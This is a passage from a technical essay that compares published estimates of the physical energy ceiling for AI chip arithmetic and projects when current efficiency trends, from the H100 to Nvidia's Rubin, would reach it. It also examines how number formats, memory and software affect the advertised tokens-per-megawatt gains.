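The essay puts GPUs of 2021 at a few hundred electrons per switch, or about 100 times the limit for single-electron transistors. If each single-electron transistor had to drive about ten one-electron wire segments, the gap would be closer to a factor of ten. One transistor and ten segments at 1 electronvolt each use 1.8×10^-18 joule. In a later exchange, Cannell gave almost the same figure, 2×10^-18 joule, as the minimum for a fast switch, compared with 5×10^-18 joule in chips of the time.

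At that minimum, 10^-15 joule is enough for 500 switches. Cannell didn't present 10^-15 joule per operation as an absolute lower limit, however, and thought it already looked achievable for 4-bit operations and perhaps for 8-bit ones. The figure also excludes fetching data from distant memory. Cannell estimated that fetching one bit from a centimetre away takes 10^-12 joule, a thousand times the energy of the operation itself.

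The essay attracted little technical criticism until a reader posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. Critics then objected to the tile model, arguing that a wire erases nothing, so the Landauer limit doesn't apply along it. Suppose the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometre wire rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. A signal crosses the wire in a small fraction of that time, so the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire. No tile ever holds a different bit from its neighbour, so the only energy lost is the wire's CV².

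The voltage on the wires could in principle be much lower. Signals of less than a millivolt would still be distinguishable from the noise on the wire, but ordinary transistors need several hundred millivolts to switch reliably. Using such small signals would cut wire energy by about six orders of magnitude. It would require either a tiny voltage converter at every gate or a new kind of switch, and no one has shown how to make billions of either on a chip.

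The critics are right about the physics, and the tile model's success looks like a coincidence. One electron per volt in each 1.23-nanometre tile, the length Cannell used in the exchange, is a capacitance of 1.3 picofarads per centimetre. Real wires have about 2 picofarads per centimetre, but that value depends on the insulator and the shape of the wires, not on the wavelength of an electron.

The two accounts also differ at lower voltages, since Cannell's wire energy falls tenfold between 1 volt and 0.1 volts, whereas CV² falls a hundredfold. The switching energy of Intel's experimental core followed the square law closely, falling 7.4-fold between 1.2 and 0.45 volts, where a linear law predicts a 2.7-fold drop. Cannell's estimate is still reasonable for chips at ordinary voltages, where the tile model happens to give about the right wire energy.

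### Ten erasures per operation

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group labels a rough note, gives by far the highest ceiling. Forethought accepts Ho and colleagues' factor of about 200 for current technology, then estimates the limit for irreversible computing of any kind. The Landauer limit allows about 3×10^20 bit erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it loses 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The result is 3×10^19 operations per joule.

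This has no margin for noise. With a barrier of kT ln 2, the error probability from exp(−E/kT) is one-half, so the machine's output would be worthless. *The Reversible Computing Question* (Frank, 2005) gives a limit of 3.5×10^20 elementary operations per joule if each uses only the minimum energy for erasure, and 6×10^18 if each must also be reliable. If an arithmetic operation takes ten reliable erasures at Frank's 1 electronvolt each, the limit is 6×10^17 arithmetic operations per joule. At 63 kT per erasure, the energy that kept the example chip to one error a year, it is 4×10^17, about a ninetieth of what the Landauer limit allows.

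Most of the remaining gap comes from the count of ten, which treats a multiplication as a single step. A CMOS circuit discards the energy of every signal that changes during the multiplication. An 8-bit multiplier has about five times as many transistors as a 4-bit one, so about 150 of its signals change. Including everything else a CMOS chip needs lowers the estimate to almost exactly Ho and colleagues' ceiling.

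| Assumption added at each step | Joules per 8-bit operation | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Ten erasures at the Landauer limit | 2.9×10^-20 | 3.5×10^19 |
| Each erasure needs 63 kT | 2.6×10^-18 | 3.8×10^17 |
| 150 signals change instead of ten | 3.9×10^-17 | 2.6×10^16 |
| Tenfold overhead for control and other circuitry | 3.9×10^-16 | 2.6×10^15 |
| Wires use as much energy again | 7.8×10^-16 | 1.3×10^15 |
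| Ho and colleagues' ceiling, by the square rule | 8.5×10^-16 | 1.2×10^15 |

The match is closer than the accuracy of the inputs justifies, but it shows where the factor of more than 20,000 between the two estimates comes from. Only the reliability step would apply to every irreversible machine. The other steps are specific to CMOS, and Forethought was explicitly considering technologies beyond CMOS.

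### An implied ceiling from 2026

Two numbers in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, by researchers at Sandia National Laboratories and the University of Tennessee, imply another ceiling. The most efficient 8-bit multiply-accumulate uses as much energy as 2,000 to 3,300 transistor switching events, wiring included, and the researchers consider 100 kT per event the minimum for reliable logic. At that minimum, the multiply-accumulate would take 0.8 to 1.4 femtojoules, or 0.4 to 0.7 femtojoules per operation.

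The researchers are pessimistic about digital chips. They set a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation and argue that a better digital switch alone cannot reach it, because even the most efficient multiply-accumulate only reaches the top of that range. This is true of today's transistors at normal voltage, but would stop being true long before transistors reached the 0.4-attojoule floor. Nvidia's experimental chip is already within the range, at 51 femtojoules for an 8-bit multiply-accumulate.

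### The estimates in one unit

The last column of this table shows each estimate converted to 4 bits with the square rule, except for the two Forethought estimates. Those are halved, because the number of bits lost grows only in proportion to the width.

| Estimate | Published figure | Joules per operation | Precision | What it counts | Joules at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, 2005 technology | 10 gigaFLOPS per watt | 10^-10 | 64-bit | Arithmetic logic | 4×10^-13 |
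| Frank, 100 electrons per signal | 100 times better | 10^-12 | 64-bit | Arithmetic logic | 4×10^-15 |
| Frank, one electron per signal | 10,000 times better | 10^-14 | 64-bit | Arithmetic logic, probably not CMOS | 4×10^-17 |
| Marinella and colleagues, as later cited | About 100 fJ | 10^-13 | Not stated; taken as 8-bit | Not stated | 2.5×10^-14 |
| Frank and Edwards | About 29 fJ | 2.9×10^-14 | 8-bit | A whole present-day chip with better gates | 7×10^-15 |
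| Cannell | About 10^-15 J | 10^-15 | 4-bit | Arithmetic, without distant memory | 10^-15 |
| Sandia and Tennessee, 2026 | Implied | 4×10^-16 to 7×10^-16 | 8-bit | Logic and its wiring at the noise floor | 1×10^-16 to 1.7×10^-16 |
| Ho and colleagues | 4.7×10^15 per joule | 2.1×10^-16 | 4-bit | Logic and nearby wires | 2.1×10^-16 |
| Forethought, reliable erasures | Implied | 2.6×10^-18 | 8-bit | Ten erasures at 63 kT | 1.3×10^-18 |
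| Forethought | 3×10^19 per joule | 3×10^-20 | 8-bit | Ten erasures at the Landauer limit | 1.7×10^-20 |

Differences in precision alone account for some of the largest gaps between the estimates. Frank's 1 picojoule for transistors with 100 electrons per signal is 35 times higher than Frank and Edwards' 29 femtojoules, but slightly lower when both are converted to 4 bits. The square rule used for this conversion overstates how much energy real chips save with shorter numbers. Nvidia's experimental chip gained a factor of about 2.4 between 8 and 4 bits. With that factor, Frank and Edwards' limit at 4 bits would be about 12 femtojoules instead of 7.

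The estimates also differ in what they include. Frank and Edwards started from the power of a complete GPU, so their limit includes some memory and control energy. Most of the others cover little beyond the arithmetic and its wiring. Forethought's figure is a thermodynamic floor for any irreversible machine, and we can learn very little about either it or a chip maker's practical limit by comparing the two.

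Differences in definition explain only part of the spread. Estimates that allow for noise and count the gates in a real circuit still range from 4×10^-17 to 7×10^-15 joule at 4 bits. The number of switches is roughly similar across these estimates and works out to between 140 and 500 per 4-bit operation. The energy per switch, including its wiring, varies far more. It is about 50 attojoules for Frank and Edwards, 10 for Frank's 100-electron transistor, 2 for Cannell, 0.4 for the Sandia and Tennessee floor and for Ho and colleagues, and 0.1 for Frank's single electron.

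The estimates therefore differ mainly over how small a charge a useful transistor can switch, and at what speed. Cannell's 2 attojoules is explicitly for fast switching, and Frank put the leakage limit for high-performance transistors at a similar level, about 5 attojoules. Ho and colleagues do not specify a speed. Frank and Edwards assume that a working gate will continue to use 30 to 40 times as much energy as a minimal one. If that overhead persists, the ceiling should be a few femtojoules per 4-bit operation, close to the 4 femtojoules that Ho and colleagues' model gives for the roadmap's wires and voltage. A ceiling near 0.2 femtojoule requires engineers to remove most of that overhead.

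The estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Frank contributed to both of the limits derived by scaling down real transistors, and the limits near 10^-16 joule all derive from the same formula for thermal noise.

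## When current trends would reach the ceiling

If leading AI chips keep becoming 40% more energy-efficient each year, roughly their historical pace, they will reach Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the ceiling around 2043. They probably can't sustain that pace for so long, because much of the recent gain came from switching to shorter number formats, and improvement within a single format has been slower.

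### How fast efficiency has improved

Between 1946 and 2000, the number of operations a computer could do per joule doubled about every 18 months. Jonathan Koomey's team documented this pattern, which is known as Koomey's law. Ho and colleagues cite later work by Koomey and Samuel Naffziger in which the doubling time after 2000 was 2.7 years. The gain therefore fell from about 59% to 29% per year, or from a hundredfold to 13-fold per decade. The slowdown began around the time leakage stopped chip makers from lowering the supply voltage with each generation.

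For GPUs doing 32-bit arithmetic, the doubling time over the 15 years to 2023 was also about 2.7 years. Epoch AI estimates faster growth for leading AI chips, at 40% a year. One likely reason is that the 32-bit trend holds the number format fixed, so it misses most of the gains from special circuits for matrices of shorter numbers.

These trends describe rated performance. Epoch AI's *machine learning hardware* dataset takes each chip's speed from its maker's datasheet, and few programs reach that speed.

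A new database of CPUs and GPUs, which Koomey built with colleagues at MIT, should provide better data when it is released, as scheduled, in November 2026. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) presented early results. The first published graph shows that transistor counts on CPUs, through 2025, have fallen behind Moore's law, under which they doubled every two years. Transistor counts affect efficiency indirectly, because lowering a chip's voltage saves energy but slows the chip, so it needs more transistors to do the same work in the same time.

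### From the H100 to Rubin

A chip's rated efficiency is its dense arithmetic rate divided by its maximum power. For Rubin, the arithmetic rates are clear, but sources differ on the maximum power. NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per GPU in a footnote to its June 2026 datasheet. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives 2,300 watts, from an unofficial source, and explains the increase as an attempt to stay ahead of a competing AMD chip.

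Both figures are correct because they are the two default power settings of the same chip, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). Nvidia considers 1,800 watts the setting with the best performance per watt, while 2,300 watts gives the highest speed. Customers can set any other limit up to 2,300 watts in software.

The table below gives rated efficiency in trillions of operations per joule. GB200 and GB300 are Nvidia's names for Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra GPUs paired with its own CPUs.

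| Chip | Maximum power | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 | not supported |
| B200 (2024) | 1,000 W | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| GB200 | 1,200 W | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| B300 (2025) | 1,100 W | 2.0 | 4.1 | 12.7 |
| GB300 | 1,400 W | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Rubin (2026), efficient setting | 1,800 W | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| Rubin (2026), fast setting | 2,300 W | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 |

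Most of the Blackwell figures come from Verda, a cloud provider. Verda lists the GB200 at 9 petaFLOPS in FP4, but the table uses 10, the figure given by both Chu and colleagues and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. NVIDIA lists 1,080 petaFLOPS of dense FP4 for a 72-GPU GB300 rack, or 15 petaFLOPS per GPU, which confirms Verda's figure.

The 19.4 for Rubin may be slightly too high. By Chu and colleagues' figures, the chip has 224 cores, each of which does 32,768 FP4 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle at 2.38 gigahertz. Counting two operations for each gives

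224 × 32,768 × 2 × 2.38×10^9 ≈ 35×10^15

operations per second, exactly the rate on the datasheet. If the clock reaches 2.38 gigahertz only at the 2,300-watt setting, the chip is slower at 1,800 watts. Chu and colleagues report that the fast setting raises the power of a whole rack by 20% and its performance by much less. The rate at 1,800 watts should therefore be above 29 petaFLOPS, which puts the efficiency between 16 and 19 trillion operations per joule.

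Blackwell Ultra shows the same trade-off between speed and efficiency. The GB300 version is 7% faster in FP4 than the B300 but has a 27% higher power limit.

### How much of the gain came from shorter numbers

A four-bit operation requires much less computation than a 16-bit one, so comparing the H100's FP16 rating with Rubin's FP4 rating overstates the rate of improvement. That comparison shows efficiency rising 11- to 14-fold in four years, or more than 80% a year, which is twice the historical pace.

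At FP16, Rubin is only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, a gain of 5% to 12% per year. It is no more efficient than the B200 and about as efficient as Meta's MTIA of 2024. If the H100's successors had improved by 40% a year at FP16, Rubin would perform 5.4 trillion operations per joule.

However, FP16 figures probably understate the progress. Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's matrix units only for FP8 and FP4. A chip with relatively little FP16 hardware may also draw less than its maximum power during FP16 arithmetic, in which case its true FP16 efficiency is higher than the table shows.

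The trend is more favourable in FP8, where Rubin is 2.7 to 3.4 times as efficient as the H100, a gain of 28% to 36% a year. The remaining factor of four in the headline comparison comes from changing formats. Going from FP16 to FP8 doubles the H100's efficiency, and going from FP8 to FP4 doubles Rubin's.

On a logarithmic scale, shorter number formats account for 53% to 58% of the total gain with FP8 as the reference, and 83% to 91% with FP16. FP8 seems the fairer reference because Nvidia designed both chips to handle it well, although Rubin devotes more of its silicon to FP8 than the H100 did.

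The gains from using fewer bits per number are nearly exhausted. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before reaching a single bit. FP4 already depends on shared scale factors, and a two-bit format would have only four values.

Rubin has a mode that stores weights in about three bits each, but it doesn't reduce the energy used for arithmetic. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) explains that each three-bit number picks one of eight values from a small table that 512 weights share. Including the table, this takes 3.125 bits per weight, compared with 4.5 for Nvidia's FP4 format. The values in the table are FP8 numbers, and the chip multiplies them at FP8. The mode therefore saves memory and the energy for fetching weights, but each multiplication uses more energy than it would in FP4.

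Nvidia also describes a move beyond shorter formats. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the company presented a progression from FP8 in 2023 through FP4 to "adaptive sparsity" in 2026, which skips values close to zero. Sparsity raises Rubin's FP4 rating by a factor of 1.4. This is useful if a model stays accurate, but the gain comes from skipping operations, and each operation the chip does perform still uses about the same energy. Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt the speed-up will work well in practice.

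Shorter formats also close less of the gap than they seem to, because by the square rule they raise the ceiling faster than the efficiency of real chips. The H100 was a factor of 207 below its FP16 ceiling, and four years later Rubin is a factor of 240 to 310 below the FP4 ceiling, so chips got no closer by this comparison. But with the format held at FP8, the gap fell from a factor of 415 to between 120 and 155.

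### What a new manufacturing process adds

Better manufacturing makes arithmetic in every format more efficient. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, said its 3-nanometre process would use 25% to 30% less power than its 5-nanometre process at the same speed, and promised the same saving for 2 nanometres over 3. Each such saving makes a chip 1.33 to 1.43 times as efficient. With a new generation about every two and a half years, efficiency rises by 12% to 15% a year.

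The H100 uses a version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, and Rubin uses a 3-nanometre process, one generation later. The improvement at FP16, a factor of 1.2 to 1.6, is about what TSMC promised for that step, so manufacturing alone could explain it. The improvement at FP8 includes another factor of about 1.9 to 2.6, which presumably came from design. Wider matrix units, for instance, reduce the instruction overhead per operation, but that overhead is only about 11% on current GPUs, so reducing it further would save little energy.

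Chip designers rarely use all of a new process's improvement to save power. Rubin's clock is 25% faster than Blackwell's, so Nvidia used part of the improvement to increase speed.

The industry's roadmap forecasts slower improvement than TSMC advertises, with energy per switch falling 11% in each generation, or around 5% a year. Even at the rate TSMC promises, closing Rubin's gap through manufacturing alone would take 16 to 20 more generations. It is hard to imagine what those generations would consist of, because in the roadmap the distance between transistor gates shrinks by only another fifth before it stops shrinking.

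### The dates

If efficiency grows by a fraction g each year, then after t years it has multiplied by (1 + g)^t. Setting the result equal to the ceiling and solving for t gives

years = ln(ceiling/current) / ln(1 + g).

At growth of 40% a year, the H100's gap of 207 would take 5.33/0.336, or 15.8 years, to close. Counted from 2023, when Ho and colleagues published their estimate, this means chips would reach the FP16 ceiling around 2039. Rubin's FP4 gap of 240 to 310 would take 16.3 to 17 years, so it would close in 2042 or 2043. Its smaller FP8 gap would close around 2040 or 2041.

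Because the formula depends on the logarithm of the ceiling, a large error in the ceiling changes the date only modestly. A factor of five, one standard deviation in Ho and colleagues' model, moves the date by 4.8 years at 40% annual growth. The growth rate matters more. The same factor of five moves the date by more than six years at 29% growth and by 13 years at 13%.

The next table starts from Rubin in 2026 at 1.7×10^13 FP4 operations per joule, the middle of its range. The columns are Epoch AI's trend, the slower trend since 2000, and the improvement from manufacturing alone.

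| Ceiling, in FP4 operations per joule | 40% a year | 29% a year | 13% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4×10^16 (one standard deviation above the centre) | 2047 | 2054 | 2085 |
| 4.7×10^15 (central value) | 2043 | 2048 | 2072 |
| 9.4×10^14 (one standard deviation below) | 2038 | 2042 | 2059 |
| 4.5×10^14 (central value plus DRAM, with 50 MB on the chip) | 2036 | 2039 | 2053 |
| 2.4×10^14 (the roadmap's wires and voltage) | 2034 | 2036 | 2048 |
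| 9×10^13 (the same, with today's transistor capacitance) | 2031 | 2032 | 2040 |

The DRAM row is the fairest match for Rubin's rating, because Rubin's power limit covers memory as well as arithmetic, while the central ceiling leaves memory out. Including DRAM makes the date seven years earlier on the 40% trend. This assumes that DRAM still uses 5 picojoules per bit and that chips have no more on-chip memory than the H100. More efficient DRAM or more on-chip memory would make the date later.

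In the last row, the most pessimistic case, supply voltage and wires improve only as the roadmap projects, and transistors keep their present capacitance. That leaves a factor of five between Rubin and the ceiling, which five more years of improvement at 40% a year would use up.

The dates in the 13% column are later only because chips on that trend improve more slowly toward the same ceiling. In 2036, a chip on the 40% trend would be 29 times as efficient as Rubin, and one on the 13% trend would be 3.4 times as efficient.

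### Why growth would slow before the ceiling

The formula assumes that efficiency grows at a constant rate until it reaches the ceiling, then stops growing. Real chips use energy in several ways that improve at different rates, and the ones that improve slowly gradually come to account for most of the total.

Efficiency growth would slow if the energy used by DRAM stopped falling. At 1.7×10^13 operations per joule, an operation uses 59 femtojoules. If DRAM accounts for 2 of them, as in the ideal case with 50 megabytes of on-chip memory, and stays there while everything else improves by 40% a year, the rest would also fall to 2 femtojoules by 2036. DRAM would then use half the energy, and efficiency would be growing by only about 17% a year. In 2043, the year the formula gives for reaching the central ceiling, the chip would be at 4.6×10^14 operations per joule, about a tenth of that ceiling.

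Rubin already uses much more power for memory when its memory runs at full speed. NVIDIA's November 2026 specifications list a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second. Researchers estimate that this type of memory uses 3.1 to 6.7 picojoules per bit, so running it at that bandwidth takes about 480 to 1,030 watts, or between a fifth and more than half of the chip's maximum power.

Slower growth is also likely for economic reasons. The largest improvement in Ho and colleagues' model comes from lower voltage, which makes chips slower, and electricity is still a small part of the cost of owning and running an AI chip. Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs allows 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the power for the rest of the site. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 25 cents an hour, or about 7% of the $3.57 an hour that Ibarra and colleagues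 estimate for owning and running a Rubin GPU.

On these numbers, turning a Rubin GPU down from 2,300 to 1,800 watts saves about 5 cents an hour. A customer with no limit on power supply would make this change only if it slowed the chip by less than about 1.4%.

But many customers cannot get all the power they want. Chu and colleagues say that several large cloud companies and AI labs run their GPUs below the maximum, both for better performance per watt and because electricity is scarce. Epoch AI reports that the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If grids can't keep up, a company with a fixed number of megawatts may be willing to buy more chips and run each one slowly.

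Lower voltages could make efficiency jump. Lowering the voltage alone made Intel's experimental processor 4.7 times as efficient. AI chips start from a lower voltage than that processor did, so they have less to gain, but it seems possible to make them two or three times as efficient by running them near their most efficient voltage. This one-time gain would equal two or three years of progress on the 40% trend. Efficiency will therefore most likely improve unevenly, with occasional jumps like this and a slower average rate than before.

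### Why tokens per watt can rise faster

Nvidia's advertised gains are far larger than any in the efficiency table. The company says a Rubin rack produces up to 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Koparkar (2026) raises the claim to up to 30 times, measured against the newer GB300 on recorded sessions of AI agents writing code. In FP4 arithmetic per joule, Rubin is only 1.4 to 1.8 times as efficient as the GB300.

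Tokens per megawatt depends heavily on how fast each user receives text. To keep its arithmetic units busy in FP4, Rubin has to do about 900 operations with every four-bit number it fetches from memory. In text generation, that means using each fetched number to serve roughly 450 users. Faster responses require batching fewer users together, and the arithmetic units then spend much of their time waiting for memory and other chips.

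Ibarra and colleagues examined an early set of measurements by CoreWeave, a cloud company, which showed a tenfold advantage over the GB200. It applied at one speed, about 150 tokens per second per user, and the GB200 results dated from 2025. Blackwell's software had improved a good deal since then. Compared with a GB300 running the software of July 2026, Rubin's advantage was much smaller:

| Speed for each user | Rubin's tokens per megawatt relative to GB300 |
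|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per second | about 2 |
| 200 tokens per second | about 4 |
| 300 tokens per second | 5.4 |

At low speeds, where batches are large and arithmetic matters most, the advantage is close to the improvement in the chip's rated efficiency. At 300 tokens per second, the GB300 is at its limit, so almost any better system would beat it by a wide margin. At 350 tokens per second, it cannot serve the model at all, so the advantage would be infinite.

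Memory bandwidth accounts for some of the advantage at intermediate speeds, but Rubin has less than twice the GB300's bandwidth per watt. Faster links between the chips and better software probably account for most of the rest. The 30-fold figure likewise applies at high speeds, as ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia showed gains rising from 10 to 30 times as the speed for each user increased.

Software alone can produce changes of this size. According to NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*, performance per watt on one language model, DeepSeek V4, rose by up to a factor of five in a month. On the 40% trend, chips would need nearly five years to improve that much. Software can raise performance per watt without changing the energy of a multiplication, by keeping chips from sitting idle or by reusing earlier results instead of recalculating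 them.

A site's quoted megawatts usually refer to the capacity it reserves, which is more than the power its chips draw. Koparkar says that Nvidia's power-management system fits up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget. It mainly uses capacity that would otherwise stand idle, so a site can do more work per reserved megawatt without using less energy per operation. Nvidia's 100-megawatt site relies on this system. Dividing its rated 1.4×10^21 dense FP4 operations per second by 100 megawatts gives 1.4×10^13 operations per joule, almost as much as the chip alone at its fast setting. But 40,000 GPUs at 2,300 watts each would draw 92 megawatts, leaving only 8 for the CPUs, networking and cooling, so the GPUs probably can't all run at that setting at once.

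Advertised gains in throughput per megawatt can't be compared directly with the ceiling for arithmetic, because H100-generation systems used most of their energy on something other than arithmetic. Koparkar also credits the GB300 with up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of the H100's generation. Multiplying that by Rubin's 30 gives 450, more than twice the factor of 207 that Ho and colleagues estimated was left for CMOS. The two maxima may apply at different speeds, which would make the multiplication invalid, but even a true 450-fold gain in tokens per megawatt would not break any physical limit.
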